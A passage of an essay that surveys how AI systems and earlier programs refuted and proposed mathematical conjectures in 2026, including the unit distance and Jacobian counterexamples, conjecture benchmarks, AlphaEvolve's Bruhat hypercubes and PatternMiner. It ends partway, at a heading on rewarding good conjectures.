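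A number gives more pairs if it is the sum of two squares in more ways. With the best choice for each n, Erdős got about n^(1 + c/ln ln n) pairs, where c is a constant. The exponent slowly approaches 1 as n grows. He conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, meaning that for any exponent above 1, such as 1.001, the number of pairs is below n raised to that exponent for all large enough n. The best proven upper bound, from 1984, was about n^(4/3).

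On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved the unit distance conjecture. Nine mathematicians checked and simplified the proof, and commented on it in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). Their comments are unusually good evidence about why experts believe unproved statements, because most of the nine admit that they or their colleagues had expected the conjecture to be true.

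Erdős said repeatedly that he thought the unit distance conjecture was true, and nobody had improved on his grid in 80 years. Thomas Bloom suspects that people therefore spent most of their effort trying to prove it. Gowers had a further reason to believe it. If no distance can occur very often among n points, there must be many different distances. The conjecture therefore implies a related one about the number of different distances, which Larry Guth and Nets Katz had proved almost in full. As in Pólya's main pattern, the truth of a consequence made the original conjecture seem more credible. Gowers wrote that it never occurred to him to try to disprove it.

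The counterexample is also a grid, but in a larger number system. You can treat a point (a, b) in Erdős's grid as the complex number a + bi. The model replaced these numbers with systems that also contain other irrational numbers. Each number in such a system has several complex "versions". If there are f of them, you can picture the system as a grid in a space with f complex coordinates. Keeping only the first coordinate of every grid point in some bounded region gives n points in the ordinary plane.

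Some numbers in the system have size exactly 1 in every version. If you add one of them to a point, the new point is exactly 1 away from the old one. Suppose, as a simplification, that the region contains Aᶠ points and that each has about Bᶠ partners of this kind, where A and B are fixed numbers above 1. Then n = Aᶠ, and the number of pairs is about

½ × Aᶠ × Bᶠ = ½ × n^(1 + ln B/ln A)

As f grows, n grows too, but the exponent stays above 1 by the same amount, which contradicts the conjecture. The difficult part is finding number systems of every size that keep A and B fixed, which the model did using theorems from the 1960s.

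In the simplified proof, the exponent is about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸. This is so close to 1 that the proof guarantees 2n unit-distance pairs only when n has around 5 × 10³⁶ digits, so nobody would have noticed the difference by drawing points. Will Sawin soon raised the exponent to 1.014114, according to Senger (2026) in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a Lean version of the disproof, which assumes two of the older theorems and proves the rest.

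Sawin explained why mathematicians who thought of using other number systems would probably have given up. Taking more and more points from one larger system gives the same bound Erdős got, so there is no sign that larger systems help until you let the systems grow too. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample and had even considered letting the systems grow, but found it "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out.

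The model may have found the counterexample without having better intuition than the experts. Arul Shankar noticed that it had spent most of its recorded reasoning looking for a counterexample. He thought this suggested a combination of good intuition, willingness to try long shots and a preference for constructing things. Of these, only good intuition is better judgement about what is true. A system that tried to refute every famous conjecture would also have succeeded here, but it would have wasted its time on the true ones. Melanie Matchett Wood thought that people with the right expertise would have found the counterexample if they had looked for one, but that they had no particular reason to look. She also warned that the result doesn't show how often AI systems have wrongly claimed a proof.

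### The Jacobian conjecture

Ott-Heinrich Keller's 1939 conjecture is about undoing a calculation. A polynomial map takes several numbers and returns the same number of new ones, using only addition and multiplication. Its Jacobian determinant measures how the map stretches or shrinks volume near each point. Where the determinant is not zero, the map doesn't fold or crush space, and you can undo it as long as you stay near that point.

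This is not always enough to undo a map everywhere. The exponential function can be undone near every point of the complex plane, but it sends both 0 and 2πi to 1. Keller conjectured that if a polynomial map's Jacobian determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, then another polynomial map undoes it completely. With one variable this is easy to prove, because a polynomial with constant nonzero slope has the form ax + b.

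Confidence in the Jacobian conjecture came partly from special cases. Stuart Wang proved in 1980 that it holds for polynomials of degree at most 2, and Tzuong-Tsieng Moh reported in 1983 that it holds for two variables up to degree 100. Support was never as strong as for the unit distance conjecture, and some experts expected a counterexample. Anyone could have written one down, and Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* cites a 2017 comment that a smart undergraduate might do it, but decades had passed without anyone doing so.

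Alpöge announced a counterexample in July 2026, four months before his proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, report that his announcement credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work that led to the map. They checked it with a proof assistant the same day. If we write t for 1 + xy, the map sends (x, y, z) to these three numbers:

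- t³z + y²t(3t + 1)
- y + 3xt²z + 3xy²(3t + 1)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map has no inverse because it sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0), as you can check by hand. Cook (2026), in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, notes that you get a counterexample with more variables by leaving the extra ones unchanged. This does not settle the case of two variables.

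A naive heuristic argument would have discouraged a search for a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, but it is very weak evidence about whether one exists. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on Tao's blog What's new, compares the number of equations with the number of coefficients. For three polynomials of degree 7 in three variables, the Jacobian determinant can have degree up to 18, so keeping it constant means satisfying 1,329 equations. Each polynomial has only 120 coefficients, so there are 360 to adjust. If the equations were independent, a solution would be extremely unlikely. But they can't be independent, because the simple map that sends (x, y, z) to (x + y⁷, y, z) satisfies all of them. The count does suggest that trying coefficients at random would be hopeless.

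The post also explains the structure behind the counterexample. A cubic polynomial with three different roots, such as (w − 1)(w − 2)(w − 3), can be split into a linear factor and a quadratic factor in three ways, depending on which root goes to the linear factor. Multiplying the factors therefore sends three different pairs to the same cubic. But if you know which root belongs to the linear factor and change the cubic slightly, the roots move only slightly, so you can still tell which one it is. Multiplication can therefore be undone near each of these pairs but not everywhere at once, as a counterexample requires. After fixing some scales and taking a suitable three-dimensional slice, you can describe all the pairs with three ordinary coordinates, and multiplication becomes Alpöge's map.

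This counterexample fits in a short social media post, unlike the general construction that refuted the unit distance conjecture. Both conjectures had seemed better supported than they were, partly because many able people had failed to refute them. Such failures are weaker evidence for a conjecture when most of those people were trying to prove it or were looking for counterexamples in the same few places.

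### What happens to ordinary conjectures

Famous refutations don't show how often mathematicians' conjectures are wrong in general. Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, came closer to measuring this by testing conjectures from ordinary new papers. They collected conjectures from mathematics preprints, most posted since February 2026, and used language models to remove any that seemed already settled, which left 1,924. They then chose 200 papers at random and one conjecture from each.

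OpenAI's models tried to settle each conjecture in up to three rounds. GPT-5.6 Sol went first, with the full paper and web access. GPT-5.6 Sol Pro then tried the conjectures that were left, and GPT-6 Astra Pro tried those still unsettled. Each model saw the earlier attempts. An attempt typically cost between about $0.40 and $1.70.

| Round | Conjectures attempted | Proposed counterexamples | Proposed proofs |
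|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 49 | 33 |
| 2 | 118 | 15 | 11 |
| 3 | 92 | 6 | 11 |
| Total | 200 | 70 | 55 |

The models proposed counterexamples to 70 of the 200 new conjectures. If all 70 are correct, at least 35% of the conjectures are false. The true share could easily be much lower, because no experts checked the answers. Although 84% of the answers passed a review by a fresh copy of the model that had produced them, two copies of a model may make the same mistakes.

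Many of the counterexamples also relied on careless wording. One refuted a statement about graphs, which are networks of points and links, with a graph that has a single point and no links. Another used the trivial group, which has only one element. The mathematicians who made these conjectures had probably not meant to include such cases, and counterexamples of this kind show that a condition was left out, not that the mathematicians' intuition failed. In their reviews, the models rated about 60% of the counterexamples from the first two rounds as "off-the-shelf", meaning a specialist would routinely try them. Most of those from the last round were less obvious.

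Counterexamples far outnumbered proofs in the first round, but by the last round, after the easier conjectures had dropped out, there were nearly twice as many proofs as counterexamples. One explanation is that a single example can refute a false conjecture quickly, so the conjectures that survive are more likely to be true. But the last round also used a stronger model and produced only 17 results.

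The proofs call for similar caution, because several of the conjectures had already been settled in later papers that the filters missed, and other proofs followed easily from known theorems. Jenne and colleagues point out that mathematicians publish some conjectures without trying very hard to settle them, often because they expect somebody to make progress soon.

*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) removed most doubts about correctness by requiring formal proofs. It stated 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences in Lean. To settle a conjecture, a model had to prove either it or its negation. With a limit of $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 of them, or 30%. On a random subset of 100, with a limit of $200, Claude Fable 5 settled 44%. The success rate rose by about ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in spending, with no clear sign of levelling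 off.

These percentages combine proofs and disproofs, so they are not error rates. The sample is also unusual. A language model picked the conjectures from a larger set of 2,649, leaving out famous problems and preferring those that looked suitable for automated proof. One mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of them. Nearly half concerned sequences whose database entries listed no references or links, so probably few people had ever worked on those conjectures. Some of the Lean versions may also differ from what the proposer meant. The test is better evidence of how little attention many published conjectures had received than of how well people guess.

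### Why famous conjectures are a biased sample

A conjecture usually becomes famous only if nobody refutes it quickly. The examples people usually cite when they praise human intuition, conjectures that lasted for decades and then turned out to be true, can therefore overstate how often mathematicians guess correctly. Suppose mathematicians make 1,000 conjectures and half are true. If colleagues soon refute 450 of the 500 false ones, 550 survive, and 91% of those are true. A historian who studied only the survivors would conclude that mathematicians guess extremely well, although only half of their conjectures were true. Lipton's conjecture about finite groups lasted only minutes, and we know about it only because he joked about it.

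Famous failures are a biased sample too. Books retell the stories of Gauss's estimate and Pólya's conjecture because the exceptions are surprisingly large, while thousands of conjectures that failed at small numbers are forgotten. The AI refutations of 2026 are also biased, since companies announce the conjectures their systems refute but not the ones they fail to refute. A counterexample is often quicker to find and check than a proof, so a new method may refute many conjectures before it proves many. Other long-standing conjectures were proved in the same year, including the Riemann hypothesis.

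A random sample of published conjectures avoids only part of the problem, because mathematicians throw out their worst guesses before they publish. Almost nobody writes down the intermediate statements they tried and abandoned while looking for a proof.

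## What computer systems have conjectured

Computer programs have been making mathematical conjectures for fifty years. Their output is easy to overrate, because a person who picks out a program's best conjecture has done part of the work. To judge a system, we need to know who chose its subject, what produced the candidate conjectures and who filtered them. We also need to know how many were false, trivial or already known, and whether other mathematicians pursued any of them.

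### Programs before language models

Douglas Lenat's program AM, the subject of his 1976 Stanford thesis, started with about a hundred basic concepts, such as sets and lists, and about 250 rules of thumb for changing concepts and deciding which were interesting. It reached the whole numbers, multiplication, primes and then Goldbach's conjecture, all of which were already known. In 1984 Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna argued that the thesis did not describe the program accurately, so nobody could tell how much it had found by itself. The same year, Lenat and John Seely Brown conceded that AM owed much to the programming language Lisp. AM's concepts were short Lisp programs, and a small change to one often produces another meaningful piece of elementary mathematics, so the choice of Lisp had already filtered out some meaningless concepts.

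In the 1980s, Siemion Fajtlowicz began developing Graffiti at the University of Houston, a program that made conjectures about graphs, which are networks of points joined by links. Fajtlowicz chose the properties to compare, and the program combined them into inequalities. Its best-known filter keeps an inequality only if it holds for every graph in the program's collection and gives a better bound for at least one of them than every inequality kept so far.

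Suppose the collection contains a triangle, a ring of seven points and a star with four arms. The program is searching for lower bounds on the independence number, the size of the largest set of points with no links between them. This number is 1 for the triangle, 3 for the ring and 4 for the star.

| The independence number is at least… | Triangle | Ring | Star | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
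| the average distance between points | 1 | 2 | 1.6 | keep |
| the radius (steps from the most central point to the farthest one) | 1 | 3 | 1 | keep |
| the number of points minus the number of links | 0 | 0 | 1 | drop |
| half the number of points | 1.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | drop |

The program keeps the radius because the radius gives 3 for the ring, while the average distance gives only 2. The next candidate holds for all three graphs but never improves on the first two. The last candidate is false for the triangle and the ring.

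Graffiti conjectured an inequality about the average distance in a graph, and Fan Chung proved it for all connected graphs in 1988. Fajtlowicz circulated a list of the program's conjectures, which led to dozens of papers. Graffiti's successors, TxGraffiti and The Optimist, still test inequalities on a fixed table of objects. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that people still have to judge which inequalities are new and interesting.

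In 2021 a group at the Technion in Israel published the Ramanujan Machine, which searches for formulas for constants such as e and π. One of its methods calculates the two sides of many possible equations to a few digits, looks for matches, and then tests the matches to many more digits. One result was

e/(e − 2) = 4 − 1/(5 − 2/(6 − 3/(7 − …)))

If you stop at the 7, the right-hand side is 3.7845, close to the true value of 3.7844. Matching hundreds of digits is excellent evidence that a formula is true, but it doesn't show whether the formula is new. When the group announced its first formulas in 2019, the number theorist Frank Calegari objected that they were already known or followed easily from classical results. The group later added formulas for constants that mathematicians understand less well.

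Machine learning contributed less directly to the discovery of murmurations in 2022. Yang-Hui He, Kyu-Hwan Lee and Thomas Oliver had trained simple models to predict the rank of an elliptic curve from the counts Nₚ, which Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer had multiplied sixty years earlier. The models did surprisingly well. Alexey Pozdnyakov, a student working with them, then averaged p + 1 − Nₚ over thousands of curves with the same rank and similar complexity. As p grew, the averages rose and fell in waves, which reminded the group of flocks of starlings. Other number theorists soon studied the pattern, and Nina Zubrilina proved a formula for a similar one in modular forms.

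*Mapping Mathematical Hardness* (2026) quotes a test that Birch has since proposed for discoveries made with a machine's help. Among other things, a discovery should uncover a concrete mathematical structure and be important enough to start new research. Murmurations meet both conditions, but people chose what to plot and saw the waves.

### Variations on known theorems

A language model can write new statements in any area of mathematics, so its developers no longer have to choose in advance what its conjectures will be built from. Onda, Kasaura and colleagues (2025), in *LeanConjecturer*, gave OpenAI's o3 model 40 files from Mathlib and asked for theorems "similar but not identical" to those in each file. They fed the new statements back to the model for up to 15 rounds. The model produced 412 candidates from one file that contained a single theorem. Lean then filtered the candidates.

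| Filter | Candidates left |
|---|---|
| None | 12,289 |
| Lean can read the statement | 10,950 |
| It does not follow in one step from Mathlib or an earlier candidate | 4,130 |
| A simple automatic tool cannot prove it | 3,776 |

About 62% of the readable statements followed in one step from something already in Mathlib. The rest, which Onda and colleagues call novel, were new only to Mathlib. One of the theorems they verified is that the union of two semi-open sets is semi-open. Semi-open sets are a slightly looser version of the open sets studied in topology. Norman Levine proved this theorem in 1963, in the paper that introduced semi-open sets. Another is that the empty set is semi-open, which is trivial.

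Nobody knows how many of the 3,776 candidates are true. An automatic prover made 128 attempts at each candidate in one batch of 192 about topology. It proved 47 of them before extra training and 50 after. The others might be false or too hard for that prover.

This experiment provides little evidence of how well o3 could conjecture, because the prompt asked for slight variations. Onda and colleagues wanted practice material for automatic provers, and variations are fine for that purpose.

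*Mining Math Conjectures from LLMs* (2024) combined a language model with GAP, a program that calculates with groups and can test a guess on many examples. The paper describes the conjectures that survived testing as original but simple. *Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* (2025) reports that a loop of conjecturing and proving rediscovered a research-level theorem, but adds that the statements it highlights were "relatively natural to conjecture".

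### Hypercubes in the Bruhat order

A more surprising discovery, made with Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, concerned permutations, the different ways to order a list. One permutation is above another in the Bruhat order if you can reach it from the other by repeatedly swapping two entries, with each swap leaving more pairs out of order than before. The Bruhat interval between two permutations contains both of them and every permutation that is above one and below the other.

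In *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes*, Ellenberg, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026) looked for pairs of permutations with a large d-invariant, which measures how complicated the interval between them is. For permutations of n elements, with n even, their best construction gave a d-invariant of 2n − 4, and they wanted to know whether a larger value was possible.

In AlphaEvolve, language models write variations on computer programs, a scoring program tests the results, and the best become the starting point for more variations. The researchers wrote the scoring program, which averaged the d-invariants for every n from 10 to 50. In the prompt, they asked for a general construction rather than a clever search. The system evaluated 3,000 to 5,000 programs overnight, which would have cost about $70 at public prices.

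The winning program was long, and much of its code did nothing. But when n is a power of 2, the part that mattered followed a very simple rule. For n = 8, write the numbers from 0 to 7 with three binary digits and read each one backwards. For example, 1 is 001, which becomes 100, or 4. The list 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 turns into

0, 4, 2, 6, 1, 5, 3, 7

This is the lower permutation, and the upper one is the same list in reverse order. When n = 2ᵐ, the d-invariant of this pair is m × 2ᵐ⁻¹, which soon exceeds that of the old construction as m grows.

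| n | Old construction | AlphaEvolve's construction |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12 | 12 |
| 16 | 28 | 32 |
| 64 | 124 | 192 |
| 1,024 | 2,044 | 5,120 |

The mathematicians then noticed that for n = 8 and n = 16, a polynomial attached to the interval had the form a hypercube would give. In a hypercube of dimension d, each permutation corresponds to one setting of d on–off switches, so the hypercube contains 2ᵈ permutations. For n = 4, the interval is a hypercube of dimension 4, containing 16 of the 24 permutations. Ellenberg and colleagues guessed that the interval is a hypercube whenever n is a power of 2, and then proved it.

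These hypercubes have more than half the largest possible dimension. There are fewer than nⁿ permutations of n things, and when n = 2ᵐ, nⁿ equals 2 to the power m × 2ᵐ. A hypercube of dimension d contains 2ᵈ permutations, so d must be less than m × 2ᵐ, which is twice the dimension of these hypercubes.

Small cases had been misleading, as they were for Ramanujan's claims about primes. An interval's length is the number of out-of-order pairs its upper permutation has beyond those in its lower one. For permutations of seven things, 93% of the intervals of length 3 are hypercubes, but only 64 of the 313,063 intervals of length 9 are, and none of the longer ones. Someone could reasonably guess from these counts that large hypercubes don't exist. The mathematicians had found the pair for n = 8 before they used AlphaEvolve, but they hadn't noticed the rule behind it.

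People chose the subject, AlphaEvolve produced a rule, and people saw what the rule meant. "We didn't ask AlphaEvolve to find big hypercubes," Ellenberg said in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*. A program that works for every n anyone has tried is in effect a conjecture that it always works. That conjecture came from AlphaEvolve, while the one about hypercubes came from the mathematicians, who already suspected that hypercubes were related to large d-invariants. Neither the question nor the permutations were entirely new, since Nathan Reading had asked in his doctoral thesis how large such hypercubes can be, and the permutations appear in work on numerical integration. The researchers searched AlphaEvolve's logs and found mentions of reversed binary digits, but no mention of that work.

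The researchers' filter nearly discarded the discovery. Some earlier programs had used reversed digits, but they scored low because they did badly whenever n was not a power of 2. Luckily, the system later used the idea again in a program that also worked for other lengths.

AlphaEvolve does not usually do this well. When Tao and three colleagues tried it on 67 problems in 2025, AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known answer for 23, matched that answer for 36 and fell short on 8. Such improvements are typically hard to interpret, according to Ellenberg and colleagues, and a record-breaking example that nobody can explain doesn't suggest a general statement.

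### PatternMiner

PatternMiner hands over more of the process to a language model. In the knot project, people trained the network, interpreted it and stated the conjecture. In PatternMiner, an agent does all of this. Zeng, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *PatternMiner*, describe the following cycle:

1. A person gives the agent a broad objective, a budget and perhaps some papers to read.
2. The agent chooses something for a small model to predict and generates examples with mathematical software.
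3. It trains the small model, which may be a neural network or just a few decision rules, and tests it on examples outside the training data.
4. It investigates which features the predictions depend on, and turns what it finds into a precise conjecture.
5. It compares the conjecture with the literature and searches for counterexamples. Any counterexample helps to correct the conjecture or becomes data for the next round.

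The agent can also try to prove a conjecture at any point.

In one investigation, the agent trained a model to predict when a Kronecker coefficient is zero. This coefficient is defined for three partitions of the same number n, and it counts how often one basic type of symmetry appears when you combine two others. The model relied mostly on the largest part of each partition, which led the agent to a rule about the three numbers left when each largest part is subtracted from n. If one of these numbers is greater than the sum of the other two, the coefficient is zero. For 9 + 1, 8 + 2 and 5 + 5, the numbers are 1, 2 and 5, so the coefficient is zero.

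The rule is correct, but Francis Murnaghan had found it decades earlier. The agent then guessed that a similar rule would work for the two largest parts, but a counterexample refuted it. The obvious version, which subtracts both parts from n, fails for n = 3. For the partitions 2 + 1, 2 + 1 and 1 + 1 + 1, the results are 0, 0 and 1, but the coefficient is 1.

Zeng and colleagues tried PatternMiner on five problems from a 2000 survey by the combinatorialist Richard Stanley. In most of them, the task is to find what certain nonnegative numbers count. As a simple example, the coefficient of xᵏ in (1 + x)ⁿ counts the ways to choose k things from n.

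| Subject | Sessions | New theorems | Rediscovered | Refuted or still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schubert structure constants | 61 | limits of a test for zeros; an inequality | two conditions for zeros | – |
| Kronecker coefficients | 17 | none | two bounds | rule for two parts refuted; a link with the number of distinct parts open |
| Row sums of character tables | 33 | a formula and a fast algorithm | formulas for a special family | a pairing rule refuted |
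| Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials | 62 | restrictions on possible counterexamples of length 13 | known cases up to length 12 | two bounds open |
| Monomial immanants | 32 | no negative coefficients in a larger family | none | – |

None of these results fully answers Stanley's question. The Kazhdan–Lusztig investigation was about the forty-year-old conjecture that Williamson had worked on with DeepMind. The investigation became obsolete shortly afterwards, when OpenAI settled the whole conjecture.

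The inequality for Schubert structure constants is probably the best conjecture of the group. These constants count geometric figures that satisfy given conditions, such as the lines that meet four other lines. In a more refined version, each constant is a polynomial with no negative coefficients. In August 2026, four mathematicians had conjectured that certain changes to the conditions never turn a nonzero constant into zero. The agent's calculations suggested something stronger. If B is the constant before such a change and A is the constant after it, then

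A − αB

has no negative coefficients either, where α is one of the variables. In other words, A is αB plus something that cannot cancel it, so if B is not zero, A can't be zero. PatternMiner proved the inequality, which settled both of the mathematicians' conjectures on the subject.

So a system built on a language model produced a general statement that was new, true and useful for a question other people had asked. This is strong evidence against the claim that systems of the current design cannot make conjectures at all. It is weaker evidence against Gangloff's view, because the inequality uses only familiar types of object. People had also chosen the subject, and the mathematicians had already identified a good question through their conjectures.

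In the same investigation, the agent needed human help at a decisive point. Schubert constants count figures called flags, which are nested sequences such as a point on a line in a plane. One test for zeros ignores some of the dimensions, for example by keeping the point and dropping the line and the plane. If no figure satisfies the remaining conditions, the constant must be zero. The agent was looking for zeros that this test detects only when it keeps many dimensions. It found some that need five dimensions, then six, then seven, and kept looking for more such examples. Zeng and colleagues told it to look for a construction that works for every size. The agent found one and proved that no fixed number of dimensions is always enough.

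Many people seeing the sequence five, six, seven would guess that it continues. The agent could prove the general statement but had not set out to look for it, whereas Riemann conjectured a statement he could not prove. A research student can also get stuck on examples until a supervisor suggests looking for a general pattern, so one episode doesn't show that agents are worse at this than people. But it does mean that PatternMiner had some help in making its discoveries.

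It is unclear how much the small models contribute. In one test, two agents each wrote a rule for choosing a swap that makes a Schubert constant positive. Both saw a trained model's predictions, but only one saw how those predictions changed when the researchers altered part of the model's internal calculation. That agent's rule worked for 214 of 249 new pairs of examples, compared with 174 for the other agent's. In other cases, the models often led only to known facts or to patterns that nobody could state concisely, and the theorem about immanants came mainly from algebra.

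Zeng and colleagues also tested GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol without PatternMiner, giving each model 15 minutes per problem. These models often found formulas for special cases, while PatternMiner tended to find more general statements. But PatternMiner had dozens of sessions and some human guidance, so the comparison doesn't show that its method is better.

### Conjectures drawn from the literature

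PatternMiner and AlphaEvolve need problems for which a computer can generate plenty of examples. Other systems, such as the one in *MECA* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), start from published theorems. Some of MECA's agents propose a conjecture along with partial arguments for or against it, called mechanisms, and other agents look for mistakes. The agents record what each mechanism assumes, what it establishes and what is still missing.

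For example, suppose that two methods for minimising a function follow slightly different rules, and you want to show that their next steps are close together. One argument works as long as both steps stay inside a region where the rules are similar, but it lacks a proof that they do. Another mechanism might supply that proof, enlarge the region or produce a counterexample outside it. The agents adjust the conjecture as they learn which of these is possible. If they completely prove or refute it, they remove it from the list of open problems.

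Long and colleagues produced 100 conjectures this way, 92 from published papers and 8 from broad open problems. They gave each one to QED, a separate proving system that received only the final statement and had five hours. It proved 35, refuted 11 and left 54 unsettled. The researchers attributed 44 of the unsettled cases to the difficulty of the proof and the other 10 to defects in the conjecture, such as a missing assumption.

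Of the conjectures that QED settled, 24% were false. In Jenne and colleagues' test of conjectures from mathematicians' preprints, 56% of the answers that the models proposed were refutations. These results give no sign that machine conjectures are false more often than the ones people publish. But they don't show that MECA guesses better than mathematicians, because its agents had already removed the candidates they could refute, while many of the mathematicians' conjectures were carelessly worded. The two tests also used different provers.

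In another test, MECA had to reconstruct known results. The researchers chose 20 papers published after 2023 and, for each one, gave the system seven earlier papers on the same subject. MECA could offer up to three conjectures, and an evaluator compared the closest one with the real theorem. MECA averaged 69 out of 100, while a simpler system that drafted and revised its conjectures averaged 48. The choice of the seven papers was a strong hint. The later papers might also have been in the language model's training data, even though the model could not consult them during the test.

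None of this shows whether mathematicians would want the conjectures. Kambhamettu, Krashen and Ungar (2026), in *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures*, came closer to measuring that. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 a published paper and a budget of $7, and asked for one new conjecture worth working on. Some agents could use any method. Others had to build a graph in which the points are theorems and each link describes how one theorem builds on another, for instance by dropping an assumption.

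One of the 30 papers was about Wythoff Nim, a game with two piles of tokens. A player takes any number from one pile or the same number from both, and whoever takes the last token wins. You lose against perfect play if it is your turn and the piles contain 1 and 2 tokens, 3 and 5, 4 and 7, and so on in a pattern based on the golden ratio. The paper proved that if you arbitrarily declare finitely many positions won or lost, the later losing positions still follow the old pattern, shifted by a whole number.

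Both agents checked whether this also holds for a related family of games and found by calculation that whole-number shifts don't work there. The agent without a graph went back to the original game and proposed a refinement for one type of change. The agent with a graph followed the citations to a 2009 paper in which the shifts were fractions. It conjectured a formula for the shift that covers every game in the family and every finite change, allowing for a few exceptions. This conjecture includes the theorems of both papers as special cases, except for some fine detail.

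Three language models compared the two conjectures for each paper. Of their 90 overall verdicts, 50 favored the conjecture from the agent with a graph, 29 favored the other, and 11 were ties. The models also compared the conjectures on particular qualities, with each pair presented in both orders.

| Quality | Graph preferred | No graph preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Significance | 103 | 54 |
| Insight | 96 | 57 |
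| Ambition | 90 | 50 |
| Novelty | 59 | 43 |
| Plausibility | 39 | 84 |

The judges rated conjectures made with the graph as more ambitious, but less likely to be true, than those made without it. People face the same trade-off, since a broad claim can fail in more ways than a narrow one.

A mathematician who had written 12 of the 30 papers compared the conjectures for those papers without knowing which agent had made which, and preferred the ones made with a graph in 8 of the 12 cases. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 39% of the time, so this is weak evidence. Some of the conjectures turned out to be false or already known, and nobody had proved any of them when Kambhamettu and colleagues wrote their paper. They also compared machines only with each other. We would have learned much more about the separation claim if the mathematician had also judged follow-up conjectures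 by human specialists.

### Attempts at major conjectures

In *LLM Framework for Discovering Major Mathematical Conjectures*, Wong, Zeng and colleagues (2025) hoped to find a successor to the Riemann hypothesis. They asked GPT Pro for conjectures in areas that already showed some evidence of a deeper pattern. The same model then scored its 20 candidates from 0 to 10 on how fundamental, new and significant they were. Wong and colleagues wrote each candidate in Lean and checked that Lean could read it and that automatic tools could not immediately prove it.

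All 20 passed the Lean check, but passing means very little. The Lean version of the highest-scoring candidate refers to its central ideas only by undefined labels such as "C013.proxy_object". It amounts to "everything of type A that has properties B and C also has property D". Lean can parse that statement but can't prove it, because nothing connects A, B, C and D. Two of the 20 were apparently not even conjectures, since their titles were "Multi Direction Candidate Screening Draft" and "Three Direction Conjecture List", though GPT Pro had at least given them the lowest scores.

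Wong and colleagues did not test whether any of the candidates were true. Their experiment shows that a language model could produce statements that sounded important, but it does not show whether the model could produce important ones, because only the model that wrote the statements rated their importance.

*Can LLM generate interesting mathematical research problems?* (2026) describes a more modest attempt that people did check. An agent produced 665 problems in differential geometry, the study of curved spaces. Many were unknown to experts and had some research value, but the paper calls them "not so exciting" and notes that none was like the Poincaré conjecture. Poincaré raised that conjecture in 1904, and it occupied topologists for a century. It is roughly the claim that a finite three-dimensional space without edges must be a sphere if every loop in it can shrink to a point. This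 is a very high standard, and 665 problems from ordinary papers by human geometers would probably not include anything like it either.

According to *Moonshine* (2026), the agent Moonshine looked for a new conjecture modeled on the famous Jacobian conjecture, without trying to settle the original. It studied a class of neural networks and, in June, formulated a "Neural Jacobian Conjecture" about them. A month later, Alpöge announced his counterexample to the original, and by Pólya's rules the new conjecture lost some of its support. Work that human mathematicians had built on the Jacobian conjecture was weakened in the same way.

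### Which kinds of conjecture machines have made

Machines have done best with conjectures that a computer can test, and people have usually supplied more of the important ideas for broader conjectures.

| Kind of conjecture | Examples involving machines | What people contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | continued fractions from the Ramanujan Machine; AlphaEvolve's rule for permutations | the type of formula, or the quantity to maximise |
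| Inequality | Graffiti's bounds; PatternMiner's inequality for Schubert constants | the properties to compare, or the general subject |
| Structural link | knot signatures and geometry; murmurations; Bruhat hypercubes | the general statement |
| Research programme | no clear example | – |

Formulas and inequalities suit machines because a wrong one usually fails quickly on examples. Structural links are harder to classify. In the three cases in the table, a machine produced evidence and people recognised the structure. For the conjecture about Wythoff Nim, which connects two earlier theorems, the agent wrote the general statement itself. But nobody has proved it, and the two theorems are closely related. The model in Farmer's account linked gravitational waves to maps of mass, two subjects that are further apart.

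A research programme is a family of conjectures that gives many people something to work towards. The standard example began in 1967, when Robert Langlands wrote to André Weil about a possible connection between number theory and certain highly symmetric functions. The conjecture that elliptic curves are modular, which Wiles needed for Fermat's Last Theorem, is now part of the Langlands programme. As of early December 2026, no published work clearly shows a machine proposing anything comparable. This is weaker evidence of a limit than it may seem, because it takes years to learn whether a set of conjectures can guide a field, and agents capable of mathematical research are very new.

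There is also no clear example of a machine conjecture built on a new basic concept that other mathematicians then adopted. In the knot project, for example, people defined the natural slope. *Mapping Mathematical Hardness* says that HypothesiX, its conjecturing agent, may come up with new definitions, but a definition matters to mathematics only if somebody else finds a use for it. Gangloff has therefore not yet lost the bet made in August.

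*What the Machine Invented* (2026) examines OpenAI's October 2026 release for new mathematical tools and includes a section on extensions proposed in the manuscripts. The main problems it covers, such as Hadwiger's conjecture about colouring graphs, came from people. The new tools are evidence of inventiveness in proofs, but some of the extensions may turn out to be good conjectures once mathematicians have had time to read them.

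Mathematicians have so far taken up few of language models' conjectures. Graffiti, which did not learn from data and could only combine properties that Fajtlowicz gave it, has led to far more papers. But it has had forty years, and Fajtlowicz spent much of that time persuading people to look at its conjectures. LeanConjecturer's statements were never meant for mathematicians, and most of the other systems published their first conjectures in 2026, when language models were also producing more proofs than anyone could read.

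## Whether a gap would last, and which tests could tell

If people are better than machines at choosing what to conjecture, how long they stay better depends largely on whether developers can train models in that skill. Models got better at proving very quickly once developers could reward correct proofs, but good conjectures are much harder to reward.

### Why good conjectures are hard to reward

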